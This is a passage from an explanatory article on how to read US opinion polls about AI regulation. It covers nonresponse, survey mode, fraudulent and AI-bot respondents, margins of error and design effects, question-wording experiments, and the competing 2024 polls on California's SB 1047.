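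Nonresponse bias therefore depends on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents, which varies by subject. In 2017 Pew compared its telephone polls with surveys that had far higher response rates. The results were close on party and religion, but the telephone polls overstated how many people volunteered. People who volunteer are apparently also more willing to answer polls. No comparable benchmark exists for opinions on AI, so nobody has measured this bias in AI polls.

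Offering more ways to answer can help a poll reach people it would otherwise miss. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a survey that invited people by mail to answer online and later sent a paper questionnaire to those who had not responded. Of the 5,511 people who took part, 2,694 answered on paper, 2,473 online and 344 by phone. A web-only survey could have missed many of the people who answered on paper or by phone, and they are probably less likely than web respondents to use AI. But the survey took more than four months, which is too long for a poll meant to capture reactions to the news, while Quinnipiac's September interviews took four days.

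### Talking to a caller or clicking on a screen

The way people answer a poll, which researchers call the mode, can change the results even when the sample is good. In a telephone interview, people can say they don't know, even if the caller hasn't offered that answer. On the Quinnipiac University Poll's question about harm and good in daily life, 13% gave no opinion. In its 2025 and 2026 trend figures, between 9% and 16% gave no answer on AI in education, business transparency and government regulation.

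On a web page that shows only two answers, people with no opinion must choose one of them or skip the question. In its September poll, AP-NORC (2026) asked whether the country was heading in the right or wrong direction. Fewer than 0.5% said they didn't know, and 1% skipped the question or refused to answer. When The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters a similar question in October, 7% chose "not sure", which was one of the answers on the screen.

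Web polls can find many undecided people if they offer a "not sure" option. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, offered it on every question. Only 2% chose it when asked about Donald Trump's performance as president, but 29% chose it when asked about his handling of AI policy. When asked whether they put safety or innovation first in AI, 11% were not sure, while at most 5% of Quinnipiac's telephone respondents gave no answer to its own question about safety and innovation.

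Offering an extra answer can also change which side appears to be ahead. Democrats led by 13 points on handling AI in Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters. Respondents who saw no difference between the parties had to say so unprompted. In the AP-NORC poll of adults, Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. The two polls also differ in population, wording and mode, but some of the Quinnipiac respondents who named a party would probably have chosen "neither" if the poll had offered it.

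The order of the answers also matters. People reading a screen may settle on the first acceptable answer, while people on the telephone may remember the last one best. AP-NORC reduced this problem on its question about the country's direction by reversing the order for half the sample. People may also be less honest with a live caller about embarrassing behavior, such as passing off AI's work as their own. This should matter less for a question about guardrails, because neither answer is very embarrassing.

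### False answers from people and programs

Some people who take paid online surveys don't answer honestly. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, and the result made international news (Undark, *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, 2024). To check the result, the Pew Research Center (2024) asked 5,140 adults on its own randomly recruited online panel five questions from that poll, with the same wording and format. In Pew's survey, 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 20% in the original poll, according to The Nation (2024). Both surveys were online, so being online can't explain the difference.

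The error extended beyond the Holocaust question. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* points out that young people also gave less conservative answers on abortion in Pew's survey, in line with many other polls.

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* warns that these polls are least reliable for young and Hispanic adults. Pew blames "bogus respondents", who click through surveys quickly to collect the reward. In one opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of Hispanic adults claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine. Some of these respondents may also have lied about their age or ethnicity. An opt-in poll's finding about young people and AI therefore deserves more suspicion than its overall result.

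Careless answers distort rare opinions more than common ones. Suppose one respondent in ten picks at random between two answers. If 90% of the honest respondents support a rule, the poll will show 86%. If only 3% of them hold an extreme belief, the poll will show almost 8%, more than double the true figure. By this reasoning, random clicking would make large majorities for AI safety rules look smaller and small minorities against any regulation look bigger. The effect would be different if careless respondents mostly agreed with whatever the question proposed.

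Pollsters screen out careless respondents, which is necessary even with randomly recruited panels. In July, AP-NORC removed 83 interviews because the person had skipped at least half the questions, finished in less than a third of the typical time, or given the same answer to every question within each grid. It kept 1,165.

These checks are designed to catch careless humans. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, describes an AI program he built to take surveys by itself. He gave it invented personal details and had it answer in character. It passed 99.8% of the standard attention checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person.

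Westwood showed that a program can do this, but not that many already do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that his paper and two later ones, by Van der Stigchel and colleagues and by Westwood and Frederick, overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. They accept that bad data is a serious problem in online surveys. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that supplies online survey participants, and another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026.

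Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues, who found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in the study, called the analysis "rigorous". But she thinks the problem extends beyond bots, because organized groups of people also submit fraudulent answers, sometimes using a language model.

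Leib Litman of CloudResearch, another company that supplies survey participants, has evidence of such fraud. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he describes an international trade in which people swap tips for getting into paid surveys and sell each other worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with poor English. Verasight, a third panel company, accepts that AI agents can take surveys almost undetected and give different answers from people, but its *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) argues that solutions exist. All three companies would lose business if clients stopped trusting online samples, which doesn't make their evidence wrong but is a reason to want independent tests.

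How vulnerable a poll is to fraud depends on how it recruits people. Anyone can try to join an opt-in panel, perhaps under several names, but people can't volunteer for Quinnipiac's telephone poll or sign up for AmeriSpeak. A genuine AmeriSpeak member could still let an AI program fill in the web form.

Fake interviews can reverse a narrow lead more easily than a large majority. In an election poll of 1,000 people with the candidates at 48% and 47%, adding 11 fake interviews for the trailing candidate would change who is ahead. If 86% of 1,000 people supported safety standards, it would take more than 720 added fake opponents to turn that majority into a minority.

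## How far could the numbers be off by chance?

The margin of error covers only the chance error from drawing a random sample. It gets so much attention partly because pollsters can calculate it from the poll itself, unlike errors from nonresponse or dishonest answers.

### The formula

In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. The 95% margin of error for such a sample is

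1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

where p is the share of people who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people interviewed. If a pollster drew one sample after another, the results would form a bell curve around the true figure. The square root in the formula is the standard error, which measures how wide that curve is. About 95% of the results would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The other 5% would fall outside, and nobody can tell from a single poll whether it is one of those.

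For the September poll, n is 1,202. If p is 0.5, then p(1 − p) is 0.25, and 0.25 divided by 1,202 is 0.000208. The square root of that is 0.0144, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Pollsters set p at 0.5 because that gives the largest margin, so one published figure is large enough for every question. Because n is inside the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

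But Claims Journal reports a margin of 3.5 points for the poll, not 2.8. The margin is larger because of the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase a result's variance (the square of its standard error) compared with a simple random sample.

### What weighting costs

Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise, because the result depends more heavily on the people with large weights. The design effect measures this loss of precision, and is commonly approximated as the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. In the invented example in the previous section, 600 graduates each counted as 0.67 of a person and 400 nongraduates as 1.5. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is about 1.167, so the design effect is also about 1.167. Dividing 1,000 by 1.167 shows that the 1,000 interviews are only as precise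 as a simple random sample of about 857.

The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a reader can calculate the design effect by dividing the published margin by the margin for a simple random sample of the same size, then squaring the result. For Quinnipiac's September poll, 3.5 divided by 2.83 is 1.24, which squares to about 1.5. The poll's 1,202 interviews were therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 780.

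The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes both its design effect and its margin of error, so readers can check this method. Its summer 2026 survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.70 points, and multiplying that by the square root of 1.67 gives 3.49. The published margin is 3.48, and rounding in the design effect can explain the difference.

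A design effect of 1.5 is ordinary. *How our surveys work*, The Argument's account of its own polling, gives 1.2 for the magazine's first survey and 1.36 for an April 2025 *New York Times* survey, and mentions a rule of thumb that pollsters should stay under 2.

Even the same organization may include the design effect in one published margin and leave it out of another. For 1,407 registered voters interviewed from 3 to 7 April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) listed a margin of 2.6 points at the top of its methodology sheet and 3.4, with the design effect, near the bottom. Its April 2025 AI poll used interviews from the same five days and reported a margin of 2.5 points for 1,562 adults, based on the simple formula. The March 2026 release reported 3.3 points for 1,397 adults, including the design effect. Most of the increase from 2.5 to 3.3 comes from this change in reporting,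 since the first poll's margin would have been about 3.2 with the design effect of about 1.7 implied by the April methodology sheet.

### Can a poll of volunteers have a margin of error?

The margin of error formula assumes random selection. ABC News says in its polling standards that pollsters can calculate sampling error "given probability sampling methods". In an opt-in sample, nobody knows how likely any person was to join, so the usual calculation has no basis. On a strict view, pollsters who use volunteers shouldn't publish a margin of error, because readers will assume it describes how close the result is to the opinion of the whole population.

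Many opt-in polls publish a margin of error anyway. The Harris Poll (2025) describes its respondents as opt-in and reports a margin of 1.99 points for 2,413 registered voters. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), an online poll by Bullfinch Group, reports 2.19 points for its 2,000 adults. Both figures match the simple formula, with no design effect. Harris weights its results on about a dozen characteristics, so its real design effect is almost certainly well above 1.

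Other pollsters who use volunteers do account for weighting in their margins of error. The AI Policy Institute, The Economist/YouGov and the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation all report margins well above what the simple formula gives, though the Program calls its figure a "confidence interval".

| Poll | People | Simple formula | Published margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
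| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.48 | 1.7 |
| AI Policy Institute, February 2026 (eight states) | 3,969 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| The Economist/YouGov, September 2025 | 1,656 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 2,509 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 1.0 |
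| Harris Poll, October 2025 | 2,413 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 1.0 |

Pollsters have a reasonable case for publishing these margins. Most people selected at random never take part, so random samples too depend on weighting to make up for who is missing. And a margin that allows for weighting gives some idea of how much the results would vary if the same firm drew another sample of volunteers in the same way.

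Opt-in samples can be very large because volunteers are cheap to interview. A pollster could interview 10,000 of them and publish a margin of 1 point, but if volunteers differ from the public, interviewing more of them doesn't remove the difference. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about polling error, argues that small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than very large opt-in samples, even though their margins are larger. It is safest to treat the margin on an opt-in poll as the least error to expect.

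The choice of formula hardly matters for Demand Progress' main results. In its poll, 76% of adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release, and 12% said they should not. Using the AI Policy Institute's design effect would raise the margin of error from 2.19 to about 3 points, which is still far smaller than the 64-point gap between those answers.

### Has opinion changed between polls?

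A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both polls have chance error. If the polls interviewed different people, the margin for the change is the square root of the sum of the two polls' squared margins. The share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September. The polls' margins were 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin for the change is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points.

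The 2-point drop is well within that margin. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so the two polls could easily have missed a modest reaction to the summer's security breaches.

Opposition to a local data center rose by 7 points over the same period, from 65% to 72%. The margin is slightly smaller here, about 4.4 points, because these percentages are further from 50%. The rise is larger than chance would usually produce, but its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points.

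The same test works for the changes between April 2025 and March 2026, using the design effect of about 1.7 for the April poll.

| Answer | Change in points, April 2025 to March 2026 | Margin of the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | +14 | 4.4 |
| More harm than good in daily life | +11 | 4.6 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | +5 | 4.2 |
| More good than harm in daily life | −4 | 4.4 |
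| Businesses are not transparent enough about AI | +3 | 4.0 |

The changes on jobs and on harm in daily life are clearly too large to be due to chance, but the last two could be due to chance alone. The result on regulation is borderline, because Quinnipiac rounds to whole percentages and the change before rounding could have been closer to 4 points than 5.

Interviewing the same people twice measures change more precisely than interviewing two separate samples. If a sample happens to include too many people who dislike data centers, they are counted both times, so much of that error cancels out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both late winter and summer 2026. Treating the two surveys as separate samples, it estimated that opposition to nearby data centers grew by 11.8 points, with a 95% range of 6.9 to 16.6. Using only how each person's answer changed, it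 estimated 12.5 points, with a narrower range of 9.0 to 16.1.

### Points and percent

News stories often confuse percentage points with percent. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls the rise from 44% to 55% "an 11% increase". It is an increase of 11 percentage points, or 25%, since 11 is a quarter of 44. An 11% increase from 44% would have reached only about 49%.

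GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026) makes the same mistake with the share expecting fewer jobs, calling a rise from 56% to 70% "a 14 percent increase". The rise is 14 percentage points, or 25%. It also says the share of workers worried about their own jobs rose almost 10 percent, from 21% to 30%, when the rise is 9 points, or 43%.

In these stories the mistake makes the change sound smaller. But a correct percentage can make a small change sound dramatic. The share of workers who were very concerned about losing their own job to AI rose from 6% to 10%, which is a 67% increase but only 4 percentage points. Percentage points are usually better for polls because readers can compare them directly with the margin of error.

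### Is one answer really ahead of another?

In September, 47% of respondents said AI companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop, a 17-point lead for slowing down. The published margin of 3.5 points applies to each percentage separately, not to the lead. If a poll happens to include too many people who prefer slowing down, it will often also include too few who prefer stopping. The two errors then add up, so the lead is off by more than either percentage.

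For two answers to the same question, with shares p₁ and p₂, the margin of the lead is

1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n )

multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With 0.47 and 0.30, the formula gives 4.9 points, and the design effect raises that to about 6. The true lead is therefore probably between 11 and 23 points, and slowing down was clearly the more popular choice.

When two answers split nearly the whole sample, the margin of error for the lead is almost double the published margin. In an April poll, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose the Republicans. The published margin was 3 points, but the margin for the lead was about 6 points even without a design effect, so Fox was right to call the 5-point lead within the margin of error. A Democratic lead was still more likely than a Republican one.

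### Smaller groups have larger margins

Subgroup figures need the most caution, and Quinnipiac's methodology sheets omit subgroup margins, which are available only on request. If 300 of September's respondents, or about a quarter, were Republicans, the simple formula would give a margin of 5.7 points for that group, and a design effect of 1.5 would raise it to about 7.

Published figures from another pollster suggest that this estimate is about right. In a May poll, AP-NORC (2026) reported margins of error of 5.9 points for 412 Republicans and 8.7 points for 219 people who belonged to neither party. The margin for 486 Democrats was 5.8 points, almost the same as for the smaller group of Republicans, probably because weighting reduced precision more for Democrats. Because weighting can affect subgroups differently, applying the whole poll's design effect to a subgroup gives only an estimate.

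Comparing two subgroups of 300 people each is even less precise. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, nearly three times the 3.5 points published for the whole sample. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 39% of millennials and 35% of Generation Z were very concerned about AI. That 4-point gap is almost no evidence that millennials worry more. The 21-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same answer is far too large to be due to chance.

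Readers who search through many subgroups will also find some differences due only to chance. Quinnipiac's March tables split the answers to most AI questions into 16 subgroups by party, gender, education, generation and income. Twenty such questions would produce 320 subgroup figures, and at 95% confidence about 16 of them should differ from the true value by more than their margin of error. A surprising figure for one small group deserves little weight until another poll shows the same result.

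ABC News analyzes only subgroups of about 100 people or more. A subgroup of 100 would still have a margin of error of about 12 points with Quinnipiac's design effect.

### What the margin leaves out

Researchers can measure the errors that the margin of error doesn't cover by comparing election polls with the final vote count. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign, when few voters were still changing their minds.

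The election polls' typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins implied. This figure is comparable to a standard error, not to Quinnipiac's 95% margin. If the margins had covered every source of error, about 95% of the polls' ranges would have included the actual result, but the ranges from the simple formula included it for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

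Part of the gap comes from pollsters who leave out the design effect. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues calculated that some leading pollsters should have increased their margins by about 30% to account for weighting, which corresponds to a design effect of about 1.7. They also describe four kinds of error that even a correct margin leaves out:

- Frame error arises when the list or range of numbers doesn't match the population, for example because some adults have no phone.
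- Nonresponse error arises when the people who don't answer hold different opinions from those who do.
- Measurement error comes from the questionnaire itself, including the wording and order of the questions.
- Specification error arises when respondents understand a question differently from the pollster. One person might take "guardrails" to mean a ban on dangerous systems, and another might think of parental controls.

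Averaging several polls reduces chance error but not errors the polls share. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls of the same election had a shared error of about 2 points on average. Polls can share errors because the same kinds of people are hard for different pollsters to reach, and because pollsters use similar methods to guess who will vote. A later study of 6,375 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022 found that errors had become smaller but more uniform, according to a co-author's comment on *Survey Statistics*.

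This research doesn't justify doubling every margin of error. In the same discussion, one of the 2018 paper's authors agreed that using the factor of two as a general rule "is problematic". Quinnipiac's 3.5-point margin already includes the design effect, and pollsters surveying all adults don't need to predict who will vote. On the other hand, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues think election polls are less prone to measurement and specification errors than other polls. Voters know what it means to choose a candidate, but many people have never thought about independent standards for AI. Nobody can check an AI poll against a true figure, so its total error is unknown.

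Still, errors of the size found in election polls could not reverse the result on independent safety standards, which 86% supported and 9% opposed. Doubling the published margin to 7 points would leave support at 79% or more. Support would be below 50% only if the poll had overstated it by more than 36 points, about ten times the published margin.

To produce such an error, the people who didn't respond would also have to hold very different views from those who did. Quinnipiac's response rate for the poll isn't known, but suppose it was 7.4%, the rate for AP-NORC's July survey. True support would then be below 50% only if fewer than about 47% of the people who didn't respond supported the standards, compared with 86% of those who did. A differently worded question might well find much lower support, but it would measure a different opinion.

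Results near 50% are much less secure. The poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but the true share could be as low as 49.5% within the published margin, or 46% if that margin is doubled. The poll therefore can't establish that most Americans hold this view. It is much stronger evidence that Americans who expect more harm outnumber those who expect more good, because the gap between the two groups was 19 points, with a margin of about 6, or 13 if doubled.

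## How does question wording change support for AI guardrails?

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if those slowed development, slightly fewer than the 91% who called guardrails important when the poll didn't define them. The drop was much larger in Demand Progress' poll of September 2025. While 76% of adults wanted AI companies to prove their systems safe before release, only 54% chose more government oversight, "even if it means slower AI progress", over faster progress with less oversight. Another 23% chose faster progress, and 23% were unsure. The mention of slower progress can't explain the whole drop, because the question also introduced government oversight. Some people may want companies to prove that their systems are safe, but not to the government.

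### What split samples reveal

Researchers isolate the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment. They divide a sample at random and give each half a different version of a question. The two halves should hold nearly the same opinions, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

One such experiment measured how much more often people endorse a statement when pollsters ask only whether they agree with it than when pollsters also offer alternatives. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports two rounds of it in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. In 1974, half the sample heard the statement that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, and 47% agreed. The other half could choose that view, that men and women are equally suited, or that women are better suited, and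 33% picked men. In 1982 the figures were 38% and 24%, so the gap was about the same.

Acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says, probably explains part of this gap. In 1982 the gap was 22 points among people who had not finished high school and 4 points among those with more than a high school education. But the second version also reminded people that men and women might be equally suited, which people given only one statement may not have considered. A one-sided statement can therefore gain support from people who tend to agree with any statement and from people who haven't thought of the alternative.

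Pollsters can still use flawed questions to track change. Between 1974 and 1982, the share of people who said men were better suited fell by about 9 points in both versions of the question. Pollsters who want to know whether support for AI rules is growing should keep their old wording, even if they now think it is flawed.

Changing a single verb can also change the result. In 1941 the researcher Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. While 62% would not allow the speeches, only 46% would forbid them, although the two answers amount to the same policy. Rugg explained that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook figure on the experiment. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same pattern when they repeated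 the experiment in the 1970s. Similarly, more people might say the government should not allow the release of untested AI models than say it should forbid their release.

Experiments like these cannot identify the right wording. Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that researchers can check a factual answer, such as a person's hourly pay, against records, but they cannot check an opinion this way. Very different results from two wordings show that answers are sensitive to the wording, while similar results give researchers more confidence in both.

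### Six questions about AI rules

Recent AI polls have used one-sided statements, yes-or-no questions and choices between two policies. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of a January poll of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,002 registered voters in May. The table compares their questions with some from Demand Progress and from the AI Policy Institute's national poll in June.

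| Question | Reasons or costs mentioned | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | None | Disagree | 86% to 6% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2026: mandatory "regulatory guardrails" for advanced AI | Would address bioweapons and AI evading human control | No regulation, with users responsible for illegal activity | 81% to 8% |
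| Fox News, May 2026: regulation should put protecting public interests first | None | Promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025: companies must prove AI is safe before release | None | No | 76% to 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: a bill requiring safety tests before release | Arguments from both sides | Oppose | 71% to 13% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025: more government oversight | Slower AI progress | Faster progress, less oversight | 54% to 23% |

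The off-switch item gives respondents almost nothing to disagree with. It doesn't specify who would control the switch, and the AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it didn't specify a mechanism. If respondents' tendency to agree and the lack of an alternative added 14 points, as in the 1974 experiment, support without them would still be 72%, though the effect could be larger or smaller for a question about AI.

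In the same June poll, 84% agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should make sure the risk is addressed. Someone who doubts the risk but would like Congress to look into it can't answer accurately. Harbath's question about presidential candidates has a similar flaw because it joins AI regulation to job protection. A voter who cares only about jobs would count as wanting a plan for both.

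The choice between guardrails and no regulation gives respondents an alternative, but not a very attractive one. Anyone who prefers voluntary or light rules has to choose guardrails or say "not sure". The June poll also offered milder alternatives, and support for the stricter option was lower. Respondents preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%.

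In the AI Policy Institute's published toplines, the guardrails question mentions bioweapons and loss of control but not slower innovation, compliance costs or any other objection to guardrails. The institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". That is true of some of its other questions, such as the one about a bill requiring safety tests, but not of the guardrails question.

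Fox's question about priorities asks voters to choose between two goals, but few people would oppose "public interests." Someone who thinks that new medicines serve the public might see no conflict between the goals. Among voters under 30, 66% put public interests first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over.

Fox also found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. That answer could come from voters who want strict rules or from voters who want Congress to block strict state laws. When asked who should have a great deal of responsibility, 54% named the technology industry and 51% the federal government.

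Differences in the share of undecided people also make the results hard to compare. Fox's two answers add up to 99%, while almost a quarter of Demand Progress' respondents were unsure about oversight and speed. In another 1974 experiment that Schuman and Scott describe, offering people the option of saying they didn't know enough raised the "don't know" share from 7% to 29% but barely changed the balance of opinion among everyone else. Without undecided respondents, support is 81% in the Fox poll and 70% in Demand Progress' question about oversight, a difference of 11 points instead of 26.

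Demand Progress' question about legal liability is harder to defend. Respondents chose between allowing people harmed by faulty AI recommendations to sue and having Congress shield AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". They preferred the first option by 59% to 20%, but the weapons example makes this weak evidence of how people would judge an ordinary limit on lawsuits.

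### The alternative can decide the winner

The clearest wording effect in the AI Policy Institute's June poll came from changing the option that voters compared with a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's systems. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. An advocate could truthfully report either that most voters prefer a ban or that two-thirds reject one.

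These answers are consistent, since a voter can rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. But someone who saw only the 63% would overestimate the demand for a ban. On the agree/disagree item closest to a ban, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That item describes a somewhat different policy and doesn't use the words "ban" or "illegal".

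Voters' answers about local data centers followed the same pattern. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep new data centers out of their community, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had guardrails. Both questions described the ban the same way.

The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples for some of its wording comparisons, but its toplines list the ban questions one after another, with no separate sample sizes. If every respondent answered all of them, reading about guardrails first may have changed how they judged the ban.

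Comparing wordings from polls taken at different times is riskier. In January, 49% supported giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, a permanent basis in law. In June, 64% did, after reading a new description warning that a future administration could eliminate the office. The warning may not explain the increase, because support for restricting exports of AI technology to adversary nations rose almost as much, from 50% to 64%, with no change in wording. The January poll covered ten House districts and the June poll covered the whole country, so the difference in who took part, or events between the polls, could explain both increases.

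### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

In 2024 supporters and opponents of SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, polled the same electorate within months of each other. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to make safety plans to prevent mass damage or casualties. The American Prospect reported that it covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training a model. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of industry best practices if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

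The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) in May. Of the 800 likely voters polled, 77% supported the proposal and 55% supported it strongly. The poll's description said that companies would test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. It included no argument against the proposal. Support rose to 82% after voters heard more about the bill's main provisions.

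The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) gave respondents arguments for and against the bill. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, drive companies out of California and hit small developers hardest, and they accused supporters of "fear mongering". Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure.

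People were less certain when the institute asked how their state representatives should vote on the bill. 47% wanted a vote for it, 15% wanted a vote against it, and 38% were not sure. People also supported the bill's aims more than the means of carrying them out. Safety measures for advanced models had 74% support, while a new state division to oversee compliance had 53%.

The California Chamber of Commerce published a very different result. In an August poll of 1,005 likely voters, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Just before the question about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency to determine how companies can develop AI, that "small startup companies" might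 pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such regulations could drive companies and jobs away. The question did not mention safety tests or any danger from AI.

Wiener called the Chamber's poll question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question's language came directly from the bill. The fines may have come from the bill, but few small startups would spend $100 million on training one model.

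A few days before the Chamber's poll, 65% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll, a gap about six times what chance alone would normally produce. The rise from 59% to 65% in the institute's own polls was small enough to be chance.

In September, the two camps tried to agree on a fair question. Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's director, wrote one with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of AI regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side, calls this an "adversarial collaboration", meaning research designed jointly by people who disagree.

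The poll question in the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* listed the bill's requirements, including audits, and its new state board. It gave opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) before supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

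| Poll on SB 1047, 2024 | Dangers the bill addresses | Opponents' arguments | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Included | Left out | 77% | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Included | Included | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Left out | Included | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Included | Included | 62% | 25% |

The two questions that included both sides gave almost the same result, although an opponent of the bill helped write only one of them. That makes it less likely that the institute's phrasing created the July majority. But the institute supplied the online sample both times, so who took part could have skewed both results in the same way.

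Support in the jointly written poll was also lower when respondents read which politicians, scientists and organizations were on each side, as voters would hear in a real campaign. With those names included, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

The gap between the parties also depended on the question. In May, without opposing arguments, 82% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans supported the proposal. In July, with both sides' arguments, 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans did. In the jointly written poll, the figures were 68% and 53%. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 72% of each party supported its national bill after reading both sides' arguments. California Republicans may have had particular doubts about a Democratic senator's bill, or opinion may have changed in two years.

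*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a press release from Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor of the bill, reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The release omits the question and the share opposed, and most of those voters lived outside California. Newsom vetoed the bill the same month.

### An experiment with random proposals

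Polls by different sponsors differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) avoided this problem by randomly varying the proposals. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, using online samples that matched each country's population on age, gender and education.

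The researchers used a conjoint experiment, which varies the content of a policy rather than the wording of a question. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Before judging proposals for the workplace, policing or warfare, people read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in that field. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

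Across the seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The other two features each made a difference of only about 3 points. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Americans also preferred government to company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

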